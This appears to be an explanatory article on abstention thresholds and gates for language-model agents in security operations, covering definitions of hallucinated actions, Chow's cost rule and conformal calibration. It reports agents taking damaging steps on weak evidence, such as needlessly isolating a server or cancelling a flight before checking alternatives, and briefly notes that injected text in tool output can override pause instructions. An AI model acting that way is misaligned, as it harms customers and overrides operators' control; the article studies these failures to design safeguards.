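# Abstention thresholds and hallucination risk for language-model agents in high-stakes operations

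## What it means for an agent to abstain, and what a hallucinated action is

An abstention threshold is the confidence score that an action proposed by a language model, such as disconnecting a server, must exceed before it may run. If the score does not exceed the threshold, software outside the model withholds the action, and a person or another program has to find out more before the work continues. Such thresholds stop some hallucinated actions, meaning actions that look plausible but do not advance the task. They also stop some sound actions, and that work then waits or goes to a person. This trade-off is especially difficult in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them, because an attack continues while they check.

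*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for governing automated cyber defence, describes a hypothetical incident of this sort. An agent sees files being renamed in bulk on a critical application server, a common sign of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that its operators can demand payment. The agent cuts the server off from the network, ends open sessions and freezes the identity under which the application runs. The renaming turns out to be an approved bulk migration, and the isolation disrupts a service customers were using.

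If the ransomware had been real, holding back could have done far more harm. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) includes a test case in which a server infected with ransomware is already contacting the attackers. The correct plan begins with pulling the server's network cable, and a delay of a few minutes may let such malware encrypt systems or spread. The checklist *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also tells organisations to isolate affected systems immediately, but in a coordinated way, since attackers who notice a piecemeal response may spread further before the network goes down. An agent facing ransomware alerts can isolate the server, propose isolating it, or hold back while it looks for more evidence, and any of these choices may be wrong.

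### Agents, tool calls and gates

An agent is a language model that can call tools and so change the state of a real system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, distinguishes agents from ordinary generative AI on this basis. A generative system makes text or images for people to use, whereas an agent connects to other software and can act without a person stepping in.

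An agent acts through tool calls. Each call names a function, such as "isolate host", and supplies its inputs, such as the server's address. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, sorts tools into lookup tools, which only read; verify tools, which test a condition without changing anything; and commit tools, which alter the system. An abstention threshold matters mainly for commit tools. In the server incident, reading the alert log is a lookup, checking the calendar of approved changes is a verification, and isolating the server is a commit.

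A confidence score is a number attached to a proposed action that should be higher when the action is sound. It can be the model's own estimate of how sure it is, but Hammar and colleagues, for instance, derive theirs from how closely the model's forecasts for several candidate actions agree. The agent acts only if the score exceeds the threshold, so it abstains when the two are equal.

The gate is the software that applies the threshold, and any other checks, after the model has chosen a tool call and before the call runs. It sits outside the model because hostile text in a tool's output can override instructions telling the model to pause before risky steps, as *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out. A check outside the model runs on every call, whatever the model has read. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers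 agents that run networks and IT services, likewise describes agents that propose actions and a surrounding system that decides what to permit and when. The simulated detection pipeline in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) has a small gate that lets a model close an alert only if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and a separately computed risk is below 0.9.

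Gates can also check facts that no confidence score reflects. In the migration scenario, the agent's authorisation rules had no entry for the migration window. A model could be very confident, and reasonably so given the file names, that mass renaming calls for isolation. A confidence threshold would then let the action through, while a lookup in the change calendar would have stopped it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian deliberately base their whole account of abstention on preconditions like this one rather than on the model's general confidence. They ask whether a required input is missing, whether the current state is unconfirmed, and whether anyone has authorised the step. A gate can use both preconditions and confidence, and the migration case suggests that a threshold alone is not enough.

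### Hallucinated statements and hallucinated actions

A hallucination usually means a plausible statement that a model produces when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian class this as an informational failure, because a reader can notice the error and discard the text before anything outside the conversation has changed. An agent's failure is operational, because the agent may have already deleted a record or taken a server off the network by the time anyone notices. Two works extend the term to cover such failures. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats hallucination in agents as occurring in their actions, over many turns, and *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) includes fictitious or erroneous operations that arise in the agent's reasoning, perception or memory.

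A threshold needs a sharper definition than that, since somebody has to label past actions as hallucinated or sound before anyone can measure how well the threshold works. Hammar and colleagues define a hallucinated action by its effect. Let T<sub>t</sub> be the time still needed to finish the task at stage t, supposing that every later action is the best available. The action a<sub>t</sub> is hallucinated if

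E[T<sub>t+1</sub> | a<sub>0</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub>] ≥ E[T<sub>t</sub> | a<sub>0</sub>, …, a<sub>t−1</sub>],

where E stands for the expected value. In words, the action is hallucinated if the expected time left is no shorter after it than before it.

Their ransomware example measures time in response actions, and the best plan has six: contain the attack, establish its extent, preserve the evidence, remove the attacker, harden the systems and restore service. A sound containment step leaves five. If the agent instead patches a vulnerability that does not exist, six still remain, so the action is hallucinated, although it does no harm beyond the wasted step. If the agent shuts down a component unrelated to the incident, somebody must bring that component back, so perhaps seven actions remain, and this action is also hallucinated. Because the definition treats both actions the same way, a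 count of hallucinated actions does not measure damage, and two gates that let through the same number may allow very different amounts of it.

Damaging actions are a recent addition to the definition. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) defined an action as hallucinated only if it left the expected recovery time exactly unchanged. Read literally, that covers the needless patch but not the needless shutdown. In 2026 they changed the equality to an inequality, which added the actions an operator has most reason to fear.

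Others define the term by cause. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its past actions, or what it can currently observe, such as clicking a button that is not on the page. Wrong actions can also come from poor planning or missing knowledge, so hallucinated actions are only a subset of them. The two definitions classify the isolation of the migrated server differently. The files really were changing names, so if nothing in the agent's context mentioned the migration, isolating the server was faithful to that context, and the causal definition would count it as wrong but not hallucinated. It was hallucinated under the definition by effect, because it created work and resolved nothing.

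The definition by effect is more useful for setting a threshold, so "hallucinated action" is used in that sense from here on. An operator whose customers have lost a service gains little from learning that the agent's reasoning was faithful to its inputs. However, as Hammar and colleagues acknowledge, applying this definition requires knowing what an action will do, and usually nobody knows that when the decision is made. The gate therefore has to rely on a score instead.

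### What counts as abstaining

Abstention means withholding a proposed action and then asking, checking further or handing over to a person. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian require the pause to block the next tool call, identify the unmet condition, and lead to one of three recoveries: a question about the missing item, a single limited check, or a handoff that gives a person the context needed to decide. For the server, an agent that abstains well would report that files are being renamed in bulk, that it found no record of an approved change, and that someone who knows the server's schedule should confirm before the server is isolated. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance likewise recommends that agents stop and escalate to human reviewers by default when a situation is uncertain.

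Abstention differs from refusing a malicious request. A model declines to write ransomware because it judges the goal to be bad, whereas an agent that abstains from isolating a server has a good goal but lacks grounds for that particular step. Abstention also differs from silent failure. If an agent stops halfway and reports nothing, its operators can't tell whether it stopped out of caution or crashed, and Liu and colleagues do not count a silent halt as abstention.

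They also give no credit to an agent that expresses doubt but acts anyway. They observed frontier models cancel a customer's flight, discover that no suitable replacement existed, and only then report that the rebooking had failed. Similarly, an agent might isolate the server and add a note that the alarm could be false, but the customers would already have lost their service. An agent left to judge for itself can make this error. A gate placed before the tool call prevents it for the actions the gate withholds, because the check always runs before the action.

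### The trade-off in 1,000 proposed actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 100 hallucinated and 900 sound. A gate lets through 5 of the hallucinated actions and 540 of the sound ones. The middle column of the table shows these results, and the outer columns show possible results for the same proposals under a looser and a stricter threshold. All figures are invented for illustration.

| | Looser threshold | Middle threshold | Stricter threshold |
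|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated actions let through (of 100) | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Sound actions let through (of 900) | 780 | 540 | 360 |
| Actions withheld (of 1,000) | 200 | 455 | 638 |
| Abstention rate | 20.0% | 45.5% | 63.8% |
| Miss rate | 20.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Wrong-accept rate | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Selective risk | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The abstention rate is the share of all proposals that the gate withholds, here 455 of 1,000, and coverage is the remaining 54.5%. The other three rates have the same numerator, the 5 hallucinated actions that the gate let through, but different denominators. The miss rate is 5 out of the 100 hallucinated actions (5%), the wrong-accept rate is 5 out of all 1,000 proposals (0.5%), and the selective risk is 5 out of the 545 actions that the gate let through (0.9%). A vendor could quote any of these three as the system's "hallucination risk", although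 the largest is ten times the smallest.

Raising the threshold can only shrink the set of actions that pass, so the abstention rate rises or stays the same, and the miss rate and wrong-accept rate fall or stay the same. If the threshold is low enough that every action passes, the miss rate is 100%, and the wrong-accept rate and selective risk both equal 10%, the share of proposals that were hallucinated. If it is high enough that none pass, selective risk is undefined because its denominator is zero.

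Selective risk is the only figure that may not move in the expected direction when the threshold becomes stricter. It falls if the removed actions are hallucinated more often than those that remain, but with a poor score they may not be. For example, if a stricter threshold let through 4 hallucinated actions and only 300 sound ones, the miss rate would improve to 4% while the selective risk worsened to 1.3%.

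Of the 455 withheld actions in the middle column, 360 were sound, so about four in five of the cases that the gate sends for further checking didn't need it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong action or a delay would cause, and so does the best threshold.

### Automated response and advisory use

In automated response, the agent acts without prior human approval. In advisory use, it makes suggestions that an analyst may accept, change or reject. Kang and colleagues place an advisory state, in which the agent proposes and a human ratifies, below two automated states, and give it the lightest obligations. One automated state covers actions that operators can quickly roll back, such as quarantining a single machine. The other covers high-impact actions, such as freezing the identity of a critical application.

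Commercial products included a similar distinction before language-model agents arrived. In Microsoft Defender, administrators choose for each group of devices whether remediation runs automatically or only after approval, according to Microsoft. The need for approval depends on the action as well as the product, because Defender can disrupt an attack in progress without approval even in a group set to partial automation. Waiting can also decide the outcome, since as of 2024 an action that nobody approved within seven days lapsed and counted as rejected, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*.

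Hammar and colleagues relate the threshold to these two modes, suggesting that automated incident response may require a low hallucination risk, whereas "a higher risk can be acceptable in advisory settings" such as threat hunting (searching for intruders whom no alert has yet revealed) and vulnerability analysis. They make this suggestion while commenting on their mathematics and give no evidence for it, and the risk they bound is the miss rate. Their own system is advisory, since it gives its plan to a security operator as decision support, yet they set the bound at a fairly strict 5%.

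The claim could be true because mistakes in advisory work may do less harm, or because the analyst catches the mistakes that the gate lets through. A false lead in a threat hunt wastes an afternoon, for example, while a needless isolation takes down a service. But the first reason doesn't apply to an analyst who approves isolations, because an accepted suggestion does exactly what an automated action would have done. The claim then depends on the analyst catching mistakes. With the looser threshold in the table, an analyst would receive 800 suggestions, of which 20 would be hallucinated and 780 sound. The analyst would have to reject at least 15 of those 20 to accept no more than the 5 bad actions that the middle threshold would have let run automatically.

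## Decision theory: choosing the threshold from the costs of acting wrongly and of waiting

The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong action is compared with holding back, and the rule that connects the two predates language models. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Poor printing left some numerals ambiguous, and in Chow's 1957 paper (reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977) the machine could reject those instead of guessing. The designer assigns a weight, possibly in dollars, to every kind of error, to a rejection and to a correct reading, then looks for the system with the lowest expected cost. Chow noted that misreading a four as an asterisk may matter less than misreading it as a nine. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow,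 1970) describes how the error rate and the rejection rate change together under the best such rule.

### Chow's rule for an agent's actions

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is hallucinated, C<sub>wrong</sub> the cost of a wrong action, and C<sub>abstain</sub> the cost of abstaining. A sound action counts as zero. Acting then costs p × C<sub>wrong</sub> on average, and abstaining costs C<sub>abstain</sub> whether or not the action was sound. Acting is cheaper when p × C<sub>wrong</sub> < C<sub>abstain</sub>, so the agent should act only if

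p < C<sub>abstain</sub> / C<sub>wrong</sub>.

If the confidence score is the probability that the action is sound, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the cost of abstaining to the cost of acting wrongly. Suppose that wrongly isolating a production server costs 50,000 in lost business, and that abstaining costs 100 in the time of the person who takes over. (The costs here and below are invented.) The agent should isolate the server only when p, the probability that isolating it is wrong, is below 100/50,000, or 0.2%, so the threshold is 99.8%.

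In advisory use, suppose the analyst catches 90% of bad suggestions, and each bad suggestion wastes analyst time worth 50. The other 10% still cause the 50,000 outage, so a bad suggestion costs 50 + 0.1 × 50,000 = 5,050 on average. The limit on p becomes 100/5,050, or about 2%, ten times the automated limit. If the analyst catches only half, a bad suggestion costs 25,050 on average and the limit falls to about 0.4%, twice the automated limit.

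In this example, advisory settings can bear more risk, as Hammar and colleagues suggest, but how much more depends on how often people catch errors, which only studies of analysts can establish. The example also overstates the advantage of advisory use because it counts no loss for reviewing sound suggestions. If reviewing each suggestion, good or bad, adds a loss of 50, then making one is worthwhile only when 50 + 5,000p is below 100, and the limit on p drops from 2% to 1%.

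Now suppose the attack is spreading, so that each abstention costs 10,000 in further damage. The automated limit rises to 10,000/50,000, or 20%, and an agent that is wrong one time in ten should act without asking. Advisory use also incurs the cost of delay, because the attack spreads while the analyst reads. If approval takes as long as a handover would, an isolation with a 5% chance of being hallucinated costs 2,500 on average when automated and roughly 10,000 as a suggestion. Automation therefore does not always call for more abstention, though incident records are needed to establish how fast real attacks spread.

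A 20% threshold is slightly too high, because waiting costs 10,000 only if there is a real attack for the isolation to stop. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general threshold, with separate values for acting on a sound output, acting on a bad one, withholding a sound one and withholding a bad one. If withholding a sound isolation costs 10,000 and withholding a hallucinated one costs the usual 100, acting has the lower expected cost when 50,000p < 10,000(1 − p) + 100p, which means the probability of hallucination, p, must be below about 16.7%.

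### The risk-coverage curve

Chow's rule applies to one action at a time. To show how a threshold affects a whole stream of proposals, researchers plot the risk-coverage curve, which traces selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analysed the two ends of this curve. At full coverage, the risk is what the system can achieve without abstaining. At zero risk, coverage is the highest that a guarantee of no errors allows. They proved that, for linear classifiers, some data distributions force any learner with this guarantee to reject every case, even when the data contain no noise.

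An operator can draw the curve for a particular score using only past cases with known outcomes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, varies a confidence threshold from 0 to 1, computes coverage and selective risk at each setting, and summarises the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, this area is the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. A score with a small area can therefore still have a high selective risk at the level of coverage an operator needs.

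The 1,000 invented proposals from the previous section give four points on such a curve, from 100% coverage and 10% selective risk with no gate down to 36.2% and 0.6% at the stricter threshold. The average cost of a proposal at any point is

coverage × selective risk × C<sub>wrong</sub> + (1 − coverage) × C<sub>abstain</sub>.

The table shows the total cost, in thousands, of all 1,000 proposals if each had the same costs as the server example. The lowest figure in each row is in bold.

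| Costs | Limit on p | No gate | Looser | Middle | Stricter | Withhold all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 0.2% | 5,000 | 1,020 | 296 | 164 | **100** |
| Advisory, analyst catches 90% | 2% | 505 | 121 | **71** | 74 | 100 |
| Advisory, analyst catches half | 0.4% | 2,505 | 521 | 171 | 114 | **100** |
| Automated, attack spreading | 20% | 5,000 | **3,000** | 4,800 | 6,480 | 10,000 |

The middle threshold has the lowest expected loss when an analyst catches 90% of bad suggestions, and the loosest does when the attack is spreading. None of the three is worth using for ordinary automated isolation, because even at the strictest, 0.6% of the actions let through are hallucinated, well above the 0.2% limit. A better score might identify some isolations safe enough to automate, but with this one the operator does better to hand everything to a person. The same is true of advisory use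 if the analyst catches only half the errors.

Chow's 1970 paper explains why the best column moves. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that the slope of the curve relating the error rate (here, the wrong-accept rate) to the rejection rate equals the rejection threshold. In the example, moving from the looser to the middle threshold withholds 255 more actions, of which 15 (5.9%) are hallucinated. Moving to the stricter threshold withholds another 183, of which 3 (1.6%) are hallucinated. Tightening is worthwhile as long as the hallucinated share of the newly withheld actions is above the limit on p, so an operator with a 2% limit should tighten to the middle threshold and stop.

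Many operators set a target instead of costs. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two common forms, which are to maximize coverage under a cap on selective risk or to minimize selective risk at a fixed minimum coverage. Of the three thresholds here, an operator who caps selective risk at 1% would choose the middle one, and an operator who requires 80% coverage would choose the loosest. Either target implies an unstated cost ratio. The middle threshold is the best of the three only if a wrong action costs between 17 and 61 times as much as an abstention. The 5% miss rate that Hammar and colleagues chose also implies a cost ratio, and a team that adopts that rate would benefit from calculating the ratio on its own data.

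### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Benchmarks also put prices on errors and abstentions, and most of them make abstaining too expensive. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that each test question state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns on average

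q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

This is Chow's rule with points in place of money. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining scores 1 point less and an error scores 1/(1 − t) points less, so the limit on p is 1 − t. A test that matched the costs of automated isolation would deduct 499 points for each wrong answer.

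Ordinary right-or-wrong marking sets the threshold t to zero. An error and an abstention both score nothing, so a guess can only help. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test, where a student who leaves a question blank is certain to get no marks for it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model has to write a software patch that passes a set of tests.

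*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of the argument, shows the effect in published scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Over 4,326 questions, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so it would have hurt the model's score on a leaderboard based on accuracy. With one point deducted for each error, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

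Developers who choose models by accuracy may therefore supply agents that tend to act rather than stop, and operators then use those agents where an error does hundreds of times as much harm as a pause. Stating the penalty in the question might help, although without the safeguard, all four models that Kalai and colleagues tested scored worse at penalties of 3 and 9 than they would have by always abstaining. With a single penalty, a needless patch also counts the same as a needless shutdown. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the context, but argue that matching it to real harm would be impractical in a general benchmark. It is more practical for the operator of a gate, who can set a separate limit for each kind of action.

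### What the rule needs and often lacks

Chow's rule minimizes expected cost if p is accurate, the costs are known and each decision is independent of the others, but these conditions rarely all hold in security operations.

The rule does not require an exact value of p. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, it is enough to know whether the chance of being right is above 80%. But a limit of 0.2% leaves little room for error in the estimate. To be 95% confident that the hallucination rate for a group of similar actions is below that limit, an operator would need about 1,500 independent past examples with no hallucinated actions. If an overconfident model puts p at 0.1% when it is really 1%, each isolation costs 500 on average, while abstaining would have cost 100. *Multiple Reject Thresholds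 for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for separate classes. For an agent, that could mean one threshold for isolating servers and another for closing alerts.

A gate that takes its threshold from costs needs a score that both separates good actions from bad ones and can be read as a probability. Calibration alone is not enough. A score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the actions scored 0.9 turn out to be sound. Subramani and colleagues point out that a score which always equals the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. In the running example, all 1,000 proposals would score 0.9, so any threshold would pass all of them or none. A score can also separate actions perfectly while being badly calibrated. If every sound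 action scored 0.75 and every hallucinated one 0.25, a threshold of 0.5 would separate them, but a threshold of 0.9 computed from costs would block them all.

A plausible abstention rate doesn't prove that the score works. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained a small model to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or delegate it. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but 21% of its decisions were wrong.

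Costs are often harder to estimate than probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes that they are usually unknown in practice. They also differ between cases, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives each case its own cost of rejection. In the server example, the automated limit is 0.2% if the attack is contained and 20% if it is spreading. Even a 10% chance that it is spreading raises the expected cost of waiting to 1,090 and the limit to about 2%. An operator may therefore gain more from finding out whether an attack is spreading than from refining the confidence score.

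Finally, decisions in an incident affect one another. The ransomware plan described earlier has six steps. If each had an independent 2% chance of being hallucinated, the chance of at least one hallucinated step would be about 11%. Abstentions also interact. A handover costs 100 only while someone is free to take it, and if a gate withholds 455 actions in a morning, the last of them may wait for hours.

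Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, studied linked decisions in a simpler setting, where a model writes out its reasoning on a problem and may give up at any word. It should give up when the expected value of continuing falls below the value of a fallback, such as a human expert. This rule is circular, because the expected value depends on when the model would give up later. They avoid the circularity by estimating the chance of success if the model never gave up. On a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it gave up on 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% under simpler abstention rules. An agent's problem is harder, because its earlier steps may already have changed the system by the time it decides to stop.

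### Gathering evidence first, and actions that nobody can undo

Chow's rule compares acting with abstaining, but an agent can often run a check before choosing. Suppose the probability p that an isolation is needless is 2%, under the ordinary automated costs. That is above the 0.2% limit, so the agent should abstain, at a cost of 100. Suppose it can first check the calendar of approved changes. The lookup costs 10, flags 95% of needless isolations and never flags a justified one. If the lookup doesn't flag the isolation, p falls to about 0.1% and the agent can act. The average cost is then about 62: 10 for the lookup, about 2 for handing over flagged cases and 50 for the needless isolations it misses. The lookup would be worth making if it cost up to about 48.

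A check has value only if its result could change the decision. If a check could lower p to 1% at best, the agent would still abstain, and the cost of the check would be wasted unless it helped the person who took over. Delay also counts against a check. When the attack is spreading, 2% is far below the 20% limit, so without the calendar lookup the agent would isolate the server immediately, at an expected cost of 1,000. The lookup can reduce that cost by at most 950, so if the attack would do more than 950 in damage during the lookup, the agent should skip it and isolate the server.

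C<sub>wrong</sub> also depends on how long an error lasts. If a needless isolation costs 5,000 an hour and would normally last ten hours, it costs 50,000. If monitoring reliably gets the server back online within one hour, the cost falls to 5,000 and the automated limit rises from 0.2% to 2%. Quick rollback therefore raises the limit about as much as an analyst who catches 90% of errors in advance. This supports the distinction Kang and colleagues draw between automated actions that operators can quickly reverse and high-impact ones.

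Wiping a server's disk with no backup has no such remedy, and it may destroy the evidence that would have shown the mistake. Waiting leaves open the choice to wipe the disk later, so the right comparison is between wiping it now and the best course available after more investigation. Davidov and colleagues describe a related "option value of waiting". In their setting, giving up is final, so a rule that gives up at the first bad sign can do worse than one that decides later, if the reasoning would have recovered by then.

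Waiting can also rule out options, since files that ransomware encrypts in the meantime may be lost for good. When both mistakes are possible, it makes sense to take reversible steps, such as isolation, on fairly weak evidence and to require much stronger evidence for irreversible ones. The six-step ransomware plan follows this order, with containment first and removal of the attacker only after forensic evidence has been preserved.

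## Statistical theory: what a calibrated threshold guarantees and what it does not

Chow's rule needs a score that works as a probability, but conformal calibration can use any score, however badly scaled. This family of methods, which began with work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the late 1990s, uses past cases with known outcomes to find a threshold that keeps one error rate below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds even with a modest number of past cases, provided that new cases arise in the same way as the old ones. It covers only the error rate for which the operator calibrated, which may not be the one that matters.

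### A threshold from past hallucinations

Hammar and colleagues calibrate on hallucinated actions alone. The operator gathers n past cases in which the action the agent would have chosen was hallucinated, and records the confidence score in each. The operator also picks κ, the highest acceptable probability that a new hallucinated action gets through. After sorting the scores from lowest to highest, the operator takes as the threshold the score with rank

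⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 100 cases and κ = 5%, the product is 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th score. If no two scores are equal, four of the old hallucinations scored higher.

Their Proposition 1 states that a new hallucinated action then passes with probability at most κ. If the new case arose in the same way as the 100 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions in the combined order. Only five positions lie above the 96th old score, so the chance of passing is 5/101, or 4.95%. For other values of n and κ, the chance is 1 − rank/(n + 1). Rounding up can only raise the rank, so the chance never exceeds κ.

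The argument uses only the ranking of the scores, so it works for any confidence score. Hammar and colleagues assume that the cases are independent and identically distributed, but the proof also works under the weaker assumption of exchangeability. This means that new cases are drawn in the same way as the calibration cases, so the order of the cases carries no information.

Tied scores can make the gate stricter than the operator intended. Hammar and colleagues use a consistency score that reaches its maximum of 1 when the model's forecasts agree exactly. If five or more of the 100 old hallucinations scored 1, the threshold is also 1. No action can score above 1, so the gate withholds every action.

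The gate also withholds everything if there are too few cases, because the required rank is then larger than n. A usable threshold needs at least 1/κ − 1 cases, which is 19 for a 5% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. Each case must be an actual hallucination that somebody has identified. If an agent hallucinates in one of every ten proposals, its operator would need to label roughly 10,000 proposals to find 999.

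*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that these guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. An operator has only one calibration set, which may be unlucky. With 100 cases and no ties, about 44% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true miss rate is above 5%, and about one in twenty give a miss rate of 9% or more. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, an operator with the same 100 cases would need to use the 99th score instead of the 96th. This stronger guarantee requires at least 59 calibration cases rather than 19.

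### What a 5% miss rate leaves open

Proposition 1 bounds only the miss rate. Calibration uses no sound actions, so it cannot limit how many of them the gate stops. A gate that gave every action a random score would satisfy the proposition, letting through about 5% of the hallucinated actions and 5% of the sound ones.

The share of bad actions among those that run depends on two further quantities. Let h be the share of proposals that are hallucinated, m the miss rate and s the share of sound actions that pass. Then

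selective risk = hm / (hm + (1 − h)s).

*Odds Law* (2026) derives an equivalent formula in which a gate multiplies the odds that an action is sound by s/m. At the middle threshold in the running example, the gate passes 60% of sound actions and 5% of hallucinated ones, so it multiplies the odds by 12. This raises them from 9:1 to 108:1, which corresponds to a selective risk of 0.9%.

Suppose the agent meets an unfamiliar kind of incident and half its proposals are hallucinated. The miss rate can still be 5%, but the odds that an action passing the gate is sound are only 12 to 1, so 7.7% of the actions that run are hallucinated. If the unfamiliar incident also lowers the scores of sound actions, so that only 10% of them pass, the gate only doubles the odds, and a third of the actions that run are hallucinated. The operator could truthfully report a hallucination risk of 5% in all three situations.

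A bound that does not depend on h has the advantage of still holding if the agent starts to hallucinate more often, provided that the new hallucinations score like the old ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. It calibrates only on attacked cases, so its bound does not depend on how common attacks are.

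### Conformal risk control and the wrong-accept rate

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal calibration to other kinds of error by bounding the expected value of any loss that has a known maximum and never rises as the rule becomes stricter. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A separate model assigns each proposed action a risk score, and the action runs if the score is no higher than a threshold τ. Lower scores therefore indicate safer actions, the reverse of a confidence score.

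The calibration set contains n proposals, both harmless and harmful. Let m(τ) be the number of harmful ones that would run at threshold τ. Feng and colleagues choose the largest τ for which

(m(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the risk budget. With 1,000 proposals and a budget of 1%, the threshold can be loose enough to let nine harmful calibration actions run, because 10/1,001 is just under 1%. A tenth would exceed the budget.

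The added 1 in the numerator counts the next action as a harmful one that will run. Suppose the operator already knew that action's outcome and chose the loosest threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 actions within α. Under exchangeability, the new action is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would be at most α. In practice, the operator doesn't know the outcome and assumes the worst. The resulting threshold is at least as strict, and a stricter threshold cannot increase the loss. Proposition 1 is the special case in which every calibration action is hallucinated. With 100 cases and a 5% limit, the formula allows four of them to pass, which again gives the 96th score.

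Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels that a model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average stayed within the limit, as the theorem requires, but many individual splits exceeded it.

Instead of a loss of zero or one, an operator could use the money each action would cost if it ran, which would distinguish a needless patch from a needless shutdown. The maximum loss then replaces the added 1 in the formula. If the worst action costs 50,000 and the operator will accept an average loss of 100 per proposal, calibration needs at least 499 past proposals, each with an estimated cost. This brings the guarantee closer to the costs in Chow's rule.

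With a zero-one loss, conformal risk control bounds the wrong-accept rate, which is the share of all proposals, including withheld ones, that are both wrong and accepted. *CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit how often a system accepts a wrong finding in a chest X-ray. Feng and colleagues correctly state that the expected rate of harmful executed actions is at most α, but their further claim that a budget of 1% means "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful" does not follow. Only the actions that run are autonomous, and the harmful share among them is the wrong-accept rate divided by coverage. If 20 of the 1,000 calibration actions run and nine of those are harmful, the gate meets its 1% budget although 45% of its autonomous actions are harmful.

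Bai and Jin (2026) make the same distinction in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*. They point out that a system can keep its risk per case low while acting on a few comparatively risky cases. They recommend bounding risk per case when there is a fixed total budget for harm, and bounding risk per action taken when only low-risk actions should run. The two risks are close at high coverage. For example, at 90% coverage, a 1% wrong-accept rate means that about 1.1% of executed actions are harmful.

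A system may also meet a limit on the wrong-accept rate without a gate. Li and colleagues set a 5% target for each finding. For an enlarged heart, accepting every prediction gave a wrong-accept rate of 3.8%, and their router left that rate unchanged. For infiltration, a cloudy area in the lung, the router cut the rate from 21.9% to 3.5%.

### Bounding the share of bad actions among those that run

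Selective risk is harder to bound because its denominator also changes with the threshold. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that ordinary conformal risk control avoids this by using the loss over all cases. Selective risk can also rise as the threshold becomes stricter, and Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without monotonicity their algorithm's risk can exceed its target by almost any amount.

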